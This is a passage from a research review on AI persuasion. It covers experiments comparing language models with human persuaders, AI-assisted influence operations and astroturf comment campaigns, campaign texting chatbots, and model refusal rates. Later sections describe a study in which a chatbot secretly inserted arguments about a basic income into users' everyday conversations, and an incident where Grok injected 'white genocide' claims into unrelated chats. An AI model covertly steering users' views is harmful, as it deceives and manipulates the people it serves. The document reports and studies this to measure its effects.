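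Under the restrictions, participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points, while the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. People may have enjoyed the conversation less because they had to wait a minute and a half for two or three sentences. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

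### Claim density as the explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's speed matters because it lets the AI present more facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

They then compared claim density with persuasion across 13 conditions, which were groups of humans and versions of the AI. Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average effect. In a separate analysis of individual conversations that held the number of claims constant, the difference between human and AI persuaders was about 1 point and not statistically significant. This suggests that a human who could make 37 claims in a conversation might do as well as the AI.

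The 89 percent is less decisive than it looks because it describes 13 group averages, which smooth out nearly all the variation between individuals. The relationship also held within the human groups alone, but the first two experiments had only four of those. With four points, two unrelated quantities will fit a straight line this well about 6 percent of the time.

A bigger problem, as in the Science study, is that persuaders who made more claims probably also wrote longer messages and sounded more expert, which could produce the same correlation. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted AI, there is strong evidence that the restrictions reduced persuasion. But nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping length and delay the same.

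The restricted AI's result also fits the explanation imperfectly. In the second experiment, the unrestricted AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters and led them by 4.1 points. If every doubling of claims adds the same number of points, the restricted AI, which made about two and a half times as many claims as the debaters, should have led by nearly 2 points, but it only tied. Chance could just barely produce a shortfall that large, so it doesn't refute the explanation. The long delay may have hurt the AI in some way besides reducing the number of claims it made, or the debaters may have made better use of each claim.

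Accuracy seems to have mattered little. As in the Science study, people probably could not tell which claims were false. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the differences between conditions, while the number of all claims explained 89 percent. If only true claims persuaded people, leaving out the false ones should have improved the prediction. But groups that made many accurate claims tended to make many claims of every kind, so 13 averages aren't enough to determine whether a true claim persuades exactly as well as a false one. Some models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were much less accurate.

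### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much money people donated. The canvassing firm, AppcoUK, supplied 18 canvassers and helped choose the charity they were best equipped to raise money for, Save the Children. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

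People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than a control group that had a neutral conversation. People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, a lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers. The June version of the paper reported a lead of 10.8 pence, so its size is less certain than its direction. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

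Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its prompt had not mentioned. They found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Claude may have used every technique well, or people who liked the conversation may have given it high marks on everything.

The stakes were very low. Participants were dividing £1 that the researchers had just given them, while the donors AppcoUK's team had recruited gave an average of about £36 each, presumably from their own pockets. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, argues that the result may not carry over to real donations and that the paper overstates it. That is a fair criticism of calling Claude three times as effective a fundraiser, but it is less damaging to the comparison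 between Claude and the canvassers, who were asking for the same small sums.

The facts Claude gave were about the effects of a donation. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts about the issue worked better for changing attitudes than for getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). In the combinations where participants said they learned more, their attitudes changed more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no more likely to sign.

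A correlation can also be near zero because there is little variation to explain. In the second petition experiment, the eight strategies' effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 percentage points. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each estimate had a margin of error of about 4 points. Much of the variation between the estimates could therefore be noise, which would hide a modest link with attitudes.

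### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, and five months since those in the third. Participants again rated the policies they had discussed, and those from the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away.

| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation | Shift five to ten months later |
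|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

At the follow-up, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained. The humans' remaining effect was too small to detect, as was any effect on the second donation. The AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. A larger share of the AI's effect lasted, but both remaining effects were so small that this comparison deserves little weight. The researchers also had not planned the follow-up when they designed the experiments.

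In the Science study, GPT-4o's effect shrank by about 60 percent in a month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, only 1 percent would have been left after five months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the effect lasts much longer. For a campaign, a conversation in the week before a vote could therefore have as much effect as several in the spring, provided that voters agree to have it.

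Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. People who use a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, and each conversation might strengthen what remained of the last one's effect. Or the second might do little, because the person has already heard the facts.

### Paid volunteers and strangers

The participants earned about £12 an hour to sit through a political argument. Outside an experiment, such conversations seldom arise unprompted, and most people would leave them. Kalla (2026) found hardly any change in political views when a chatbot argued covertly during ordinary use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

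All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend, a family doctor or a local organizer starts with trust that neither a debater nor a model has, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not be more persuasive than people like these. The ban on pasting, though necessary for a clean comparison, was another handicap. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words as quickly as the AI, and the results suggest that this might eliminate much of the AI's lead.

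Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world than to such experiments, and guesses that AI's overall ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than a text chat, including building relationships, holding the public's attention and deceiving people. A model could beat a champion debater in a 14-minute chat and still be worse than a good politician at most of those things.

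### Persuasion by telephone

An AI loses much of its speed advantage when it speaks, because listeners can't understand 294 words in a second. In May and June 2025, a team led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University had an AI telephone about 4,300 American adults and argue with them about government spending on either national defense or aid to the poor. The results appeared in PNAS in late 2026.

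*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes how the calls worked. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it aloud. The AI first asked about the person's position and then gave several arguments against it. Calls lasted two or three minutes. Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, although the caller did not introduce itself as one. On average, their views moved towards the AI's side.

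Busby's team mainly wanted to know why earlier studies had often found women less persuasive than men in politics. A human caller's voice can't be separated from their way of arguing, but an AI can follow the same instructions in a male or female voice. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, reports that the sex of the voice made no meaningful difference overall. People changed their views more on defense than on aid to the poor, and women were more open to persuasion than men.

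*The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, reports a penalty for female voices when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women. Век describes this as an exploratory result that needs further testing. The caution is sensible because researchers who divide a sample into enough subgroups will usually find a difference in one of them.

The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether an AI also beats experts on the telephone. At an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, the two speakers in a three-minute call can say about 450 words between them. The AI in the text experiments could write that many in two replies. If its lead over the debaters came from the amount it could write, a skilled human caller should do about as well as an AI caller.

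## 2020 to 2026: political text produced in volume outside experiments

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to read or chat, but anyone who uses a language model outside an experiment has to find readers. Reaching many people takes cheap text that doesn't obviously repeat itself and a way to deliver it. Language models have made text almost free and can vary its wording endlessly, but they don't provide mailing lists, phone numbers or followers.

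### The cost of 32,398 letters

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a new 200-word letter for each of the 32,398 emails in the Cornell experiment with state legislators would cost about $130, or 0.4 cents per letter, plus a smaller amount for processing the prompts. The letters would total 6.48 million words, or about 8.6 million output tokens, since English averages about four tokens for every three words. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens when it released the model in September 2025.

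A person who spent 15 minutes on each letter would need about 8,100 hours, or four years of full-time work. At $15 an hour, the work would cost about $121,500, more than 900 times the model's price. Text was already cheap in 2021, when Lohn and Musser's estimate for GPT-3 worked out to about 2 cents for a short message.

However, writing may never have been the largest cost. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election. At its height, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. That is only two or three items per person per week. Either the count leaves out much of what the staff wrote, or they spent most of their time on other work, such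 as running the accounts. If they mostly did other work, a language model that wrote for free would have saved the agency much less than the size of its staff suggests.

### How alike the texts become

The campaigns of 2017 varied their comments by swapping synonyms. A language model can vary every sentence, but it may still draw on a small stock of arguments. If a model has 12 arguments against a rule and uses three in each comment, only 220 combinations are possible. In a batch of 20,000 comments, each combination would appear about 91 times on average. Software that compares wording would miss the repetition, but an analyst who sorted the comments by argument might notice it. Real opponents of a rule also share arguments, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that a machine wrote the comments.

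Models seem to repeat themselves in this way. GPT-4's main arguments barely changed between the formats that Argyle and colleagues compared, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that commercial models' drafts were too alike for selection to help much. But neither team set out to measure how soon a model runs out of new arguments on one question, so the figure of 12 is only an illustration.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same human-written message. These campaigns exploit the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly. Repeating a claim might therefore help a campaign aimed at ordinary readers, but letters sent to an official who counts them need to look independent. A language model can meet both needs by repeating the claim in different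 words.

### Automating a lobbyist's choices

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a model could identify the bills that matter to a company, as a lobbyist must, and then write the letter to a politician. For each of 485 pairs of a company and a bill in Congress, Nay gave the model the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the company's description of its business from its annual filing. Nay asked for a judgment on whether the bill might affect the company, an explanation, and a rating of the model's confidence.

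GPT-3.5 judged correctly whether a bill mattered to a company 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so a program that always answered no would have been right 70.9 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 got about 20 more cases right than that program would have, because its correct "yes" answers outnumbered its wrong ones by that many. Chance could produce that margin if the model said yes more than about 100 times. GPT-3's wrong "yes" answers outnumbered its correct ones by about 90. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that GPT-3.5 improved on GPT-3 than that it would be useful to a lobbyist.

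GPT-3.5 gave 433 of its 485 answers a confidence rating above 90, but only 79 percent of those were right, although Nay calls the ratings relatively well calibrated. The ratings were still informative, because only about four in ten of the other answers were right.

GPT-3.5 drafted a letter to the sponsor of each bill it classified as relevant. For the drug company Alkermes, one such bill would have let Medicare negotiate drug prices. The model's first letter was competent but warmly supported the bill, including a provision to license competitors if negotiations failed, which a drug company would be unlikely to want. Nay had to tell the model that the company wanted higher profits, and also told it to give broader reasons for the company's requests. The second letter asked Medicare, as a matter of fairness, to take research, manufacturing and marketing costs into account when negotiating.

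Other researchers have since built on this task. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes a version of it. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), a study of strategic phrasing in legislation, uses 4,439 pairs of bills and companies instead of Nay's 500. Nay also suggests that cheaper lobbying could help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organizations, but he notes that campaign donations arguably have more influence than letters.

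### The news site that switched to GPT-3

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but it was part of a Russian influence operation and its journalists did not exist. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On September 20 they began using a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, instead of copying them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used this change to study what the model added, comparing 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

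The operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. According to one note, the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". In another, the model was identified as OpenAI's GPT-3. This is fairly good evidence that the model was OpenAI's but weaker evidence that it was GPT-3, because language models often get their own names wrong. The operators also used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

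After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busier period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues chose that period for comparison because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They can't rule out that the operators also changed something else, such as the number of staff.

The subjects changed too. A classifier rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that each article mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. For crime, it rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. But the operators had also changed their sources, so the new subjects may reflect what Fox News was covering rather than a decision to write about guns. The researchers also found a wider mix of topics after the switch, but they measured the mix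 within each article and averaged it, so the result doesn't show whether topics varied more from one article to the next.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore used the model to publish more without a noticeable loss of persuasiveness or credibility. The increase in output doesn't mean they persuaded 2.4 times as many people, because the same readers may have ignored the extra articles.

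DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. After the BBC exposed the operation in December 2023, similar sites quickly appeared under the names of other American cities.

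### Operations that developers caught

Developers can examine what suspicious users ask their models to write, and OpenAI has published reports on the influence operations it finds. WEKU (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China. One, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", posted short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu on TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also covers comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

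OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. Level 1 means the material stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. The Decoder reported that none of the operations in an early OpenAI report got above level 2. The table shows three disclosures from 2026.

| Operation | What ChatGPT was used for | Other resources | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese groups, June | Short comments and images about data centers and tariffs | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
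| International Burke Institute, Russia, August | Posts and replies promoting a supposed research institute | A website of mostly copied articles, Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia, October | Mostly internal reports, some fake documents | Researchers hired in Latin America | 5 |

The Chinese groups wrote that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills and that American tariffs were an attempt to dominate technology. Most of their posts got little or no visible engagement, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI has a stake in this debate, since it needs data centers and some of the accounts attacked the company. That could affect which operations it publicizes, although it doesn't describe this one as successful.

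The Burke Institute had a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably, and its website listed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles linked to those experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute's posts got few views, but the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

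Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that "Dark Clark" was the first level 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. It tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America through a supposed research center. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators told a superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

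OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes an Iranian operation that posted comments in bulk and placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Unlike a comment from an account with no followers, an article in a real publication comes with an existing readership.

In these cases, reach seems to have depended more on how the text was distributed than on how it was written. The operation with the highest rating used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. Three cases can't establish a rule, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion that February, attributing engagement mainly to other factors, notably the popularity of the accounts that posted the material.

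These reports leave out any operation that escaped notice. OpenAI can't see what people write with other companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used more than one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody can monitor models that people download and run themselves in the same way, and OpenAI says China's strategy for influence operations emphasizes such models. So the operations that developers catch may be the less careful ones.

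### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the emails to CiviClick.

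Neither of the headline's two claims is certain. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that the company offers it to personalize messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe him, and no published evidence settles whether the campaign used AI.

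The emails may also not have decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had reason to advertise his success. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, about 250 people joined the board meeting to comment for or against them, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A single changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered even if they swayed only one member.

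Whether the senders agreed to send the emails matters more than who wrote them. Advocacy groups have long supplied supporters with form letters, so the campaign was ordinary advocacy if 20,000 people approved messages in their own names. It was deception if CiviClick used their names without permission. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to get the messages, which would mean about 4 percent responded.

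Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to check whether they had sent the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who had not sent their emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, since someone surprised to learn of an email in their name may be more likely to reply. The staff also found several messages sent from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and one that thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule the agency had written.

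Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says that 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails from another CiviClick campaign, which supported a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that a different company's campaign had submitted in their names. As in Los Angeles, it isn't clear that a language model wrote any of these messages.

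### Counting comments without reading them

Federal agencies receive far more comments on proposed rules than they did twenty years ago. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments that agencies had published on regulations.gov, the government's main website for them. The average was about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial rules account for much of the total. Language models can't explain most of this growth, because it began long before they could write a usable comment.

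Until September 2026, a campaign could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing anything. The form asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, accepted answers up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question from the form on September 4.

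### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns lawfully used language models to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. A person usually writes the first message, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. The chatbot uses material the campaign has approved to answer questions on topics such as police reform or taxes, and it records what the voter cares about. In some campaigns it also tries to change the voter's mind. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

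Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July. He said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 2.5 million texts would produce 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. The reported number of conversations falls within the range for long exchanges, so the firm probably counts only those. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts, and the figures don't measure whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

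Another firm, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. Nobody knows how many campaigns use the technology, because many candidates don't want to say that they do. Republicans seem to have adopted it faster, but Democrats use it too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used it despite describing himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI".

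Some texting companies refuse to offer chatbots that speak for candidates. Josh Justice, the chief executive of Peerly, considers the practice unethical, and Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win worries that a chatbot speaking as the candidate could give false information or be provoked into saying something horrific. Both men's companies sell competing services, but Rifkin's concern is a real one for any campaign that lets a model speak for its candidate. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The labeling experiments suggest that this disclosure probably makes the messages only slightly less persuasive, though it could discourage some people from replying.

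### What developers allow and what models refuse

A campaign's use of a model can be lawful and still break the developer's rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and impersonation. Anthropic had similarly broad restrictions until September 2025, when it narrowed them to voter targeting and uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes. This left users free to research policy and write about politics. Neither company's rules apply to a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

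Models refuse much less than the rules prohibit. The models in the persuasion experiments argued for hundreds of political positions on request, and in 2023 GPT-4 wrote messages claiming that US elections are rigged. The main finding of *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* is in its title.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported better results for newer models. On 600 election-related prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer conversations that simulated an influence operation, the figures were 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet. At a 6 percent failure rate, the chance that Opus would respond inappropriately at least once in 20 independent attempts is 71 percent, so developers also have to watch for accounts that keep trying.

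The Chinese operations show why refusals alone can't solve the problem. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and there is no good reason for a model to refuse to express it. The deception came later, when the operators posted the comments while posing as Americans. OpenAI could recognize the deception only from the accounts' other activity, including work reports the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit.

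### How offices check their mail

Federal agencies have some protection against mass comments, because the law on rulemaking requires them to address the substance of the arguments but not to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who used to read public comments for the government, say only a few comments on a controversial rule may contain anything useful for improving it. A thousand copies of an argument should therefore count for no more than one. Elected officials and local boards have more reason to care about numbers, since the people writing to them may vote.

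The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations in 2021 on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments (ACUS, 2024). In October 2026 it asked the public how agencies should process comments. The Los Angeles air regulator was considering a secure website for submitting comments. Requiring people to verify their identity would stop a campaign from using strangers' names, but it could also discourage real people from commenting.

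Congressional offices have long struggled with bulk mail. *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) describes how staff once judged constituents' opinions from their mail "by the word and by the pound". Schuman, Harris and Graves expected advocates to send more AI-written messages and offices to answer with AI of their own, until legislators returned to meeting people in person. They thought this might be healthy, because there were already better ways to find out what constituents want.

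Software that detects machine-written text is more useful for studying a large batch than for judging one letter. On the petition website, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of petitions from before the AI writing tool and 53.3 percent of later ones. If all the earlier flags were false alarms and the detector caught every machine-written petition, then AI wrote (53.3 − 9.4) / (100 − 9.4) = 48 percent of the later petitions. If the detector caught only 90 percent of machine-written petitions, the share would be 54 percent.

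False alarms make such software a poor way to decide which letters to ignore. Even a correct flag wouldn't by itself justify ignoring a letter, because someone who used a chatbot to express a sincere opinion is still a constituent. In Los Angeles, the agency needed to know whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them, which analyzing the text could not have shown.

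## 2026: how much persuasion happens in ordinary use

Paid experiments guarantee exposure, meaning that everyone assigned an argument meets it. In ordinary use, the average effect on a population is roughly

average effect = share of people who meet the argument × effect on those who do

If a conversation moves people by 12 points but only one voter in 100 has it, average opinion moves by 0.12 points. But experiments could also understate a chatbot's effect, because people may come to trust one they use for months.

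### A chatbot with a hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service to test persuasion under these conditions. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled (4,423 people), even though the study paid participants. The service worked much like ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Participants could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. They spent about four weeks getting used to the service and doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip. Their trust in the service rose slightly during that time.

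The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 did too, but in the final survey they also had one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The other 1,422 had no such conversation, but their everyday chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view whenever an opening arose.

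Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose a basic income as the subject to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They told the chatbot to mention the idea in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, the chatbot was to leave the subject out. A second model screened the mentions, and the software deleted closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced.

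The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of a basic income. They then added an economic news story to the service's daily digest and, a week later, put suggested conversation topics about the economy and personal finance on its home page. All three groups got both features, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Participants also earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Even so, the chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, a little over two per person.

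### What eight weeks achieved

The table compares people exposed to each form of persuasion with people exposed to neither. The researchers used a scale from 1 to 5, and the third row shows their results converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Eight weeks of covert mentions | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
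| Attitude shift in points | about 1 | about 12 |
| Yes-or-no version, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The yes-or-no version counts support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote for it and everything else as a vote against. The open conversation was about as persuasive as the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert humans. The experiment therefore reproduced the usual laboratory result in the same sample where covert mentions hardly changed people's views.

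The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its confidence interval starts at zero, and the researchers call it statistically significant based on a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any point in the eight weeks. On the yes-or-no version, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be three times the estimate but could not be close to 21 points.

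Covert persuasion seems to have worked better for a basic income than against it. Among people who had opposed a basic income, the covert mentions moved opinion by 0.057 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.22, about four times as much. Among supporters, the figures were 0.022 and 0.42, a nineteenfold difference. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade. The chatbot was less able to work in arguments against a basic income, and it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. Supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one in the covert group, so the average mostly reflects this weaker version of the treatment. The researchers made the comparison after the fact and the estimates are rough, but a company promoting a policy it liked might do somewhat better than the average of 0.034.

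### Why the effect was so small

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the 40 percent who saw no mention were unaffected, the effect on the others was 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the open conversation's 0.36. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla use a stricter definition of exposure, because some mentions did not clearly argue the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who got at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives about 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

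The covert arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised a basic income, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who got any real arguments got an average of 2.7, or very roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. If words persuaded equally well wherever they appeared, 150 of them should have moved opinion by about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly four times the actual effect. So the total amount of text can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark gives only one reason and doesn't answer the person's objections, as an open conversation can.

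Some of the effect had probably faded too. People who had the open conversation answered the questions right afterwards, while a covert mention could be weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 (0.14 after correcting for exposure) for participants whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 (0.087 corrected) for those with an opening in the previous week. This looks like fading, but the groups depended on what participants chose to talk about and when, so something else could be responsible. Even the most recent mentions had less than half the effect of the open conversation.

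The effect of the open conversation would have faded too. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If the effect shrank by 60 percent in a month, as GPT-4o's did in the Science study, about 0.14 would have remained. One open conversation would then have had about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert mentions, instead of ten times.

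It is less clear whether more mentions would have changed people's views more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that repetition is useless, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

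Hidden instructions can work when people are already discussing the subject. In a pilot in July, the researchers paid the same participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. For about half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The pilot suggests that covert persuasion about a basic income failed more because it had to fit into conversations about something else than because it was covert.

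### Whether users noticed

People in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the control group did on being biased and on trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to use the service, so their message counts are weak evidence of whether real customers would have stayed.

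A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but it would be more likely to be caught. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and The New York Times reported it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders could therefore send it the same questions regularly and check whether the answers had become more political.

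Their result may still underestimate what a determined company could do, because they kept the instruction mild, did no post-training for persuasion, and told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. It may also overestimate the effect in ordinary use, because participants were paid to hold ten conversations a week, as few real chatbot users are, and the effect would probably be smaller on a more familiar issue.

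### The argument from missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were as persuasive outside experiments as they are in them, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, they should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites a campaign whose texting chatbot got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted.

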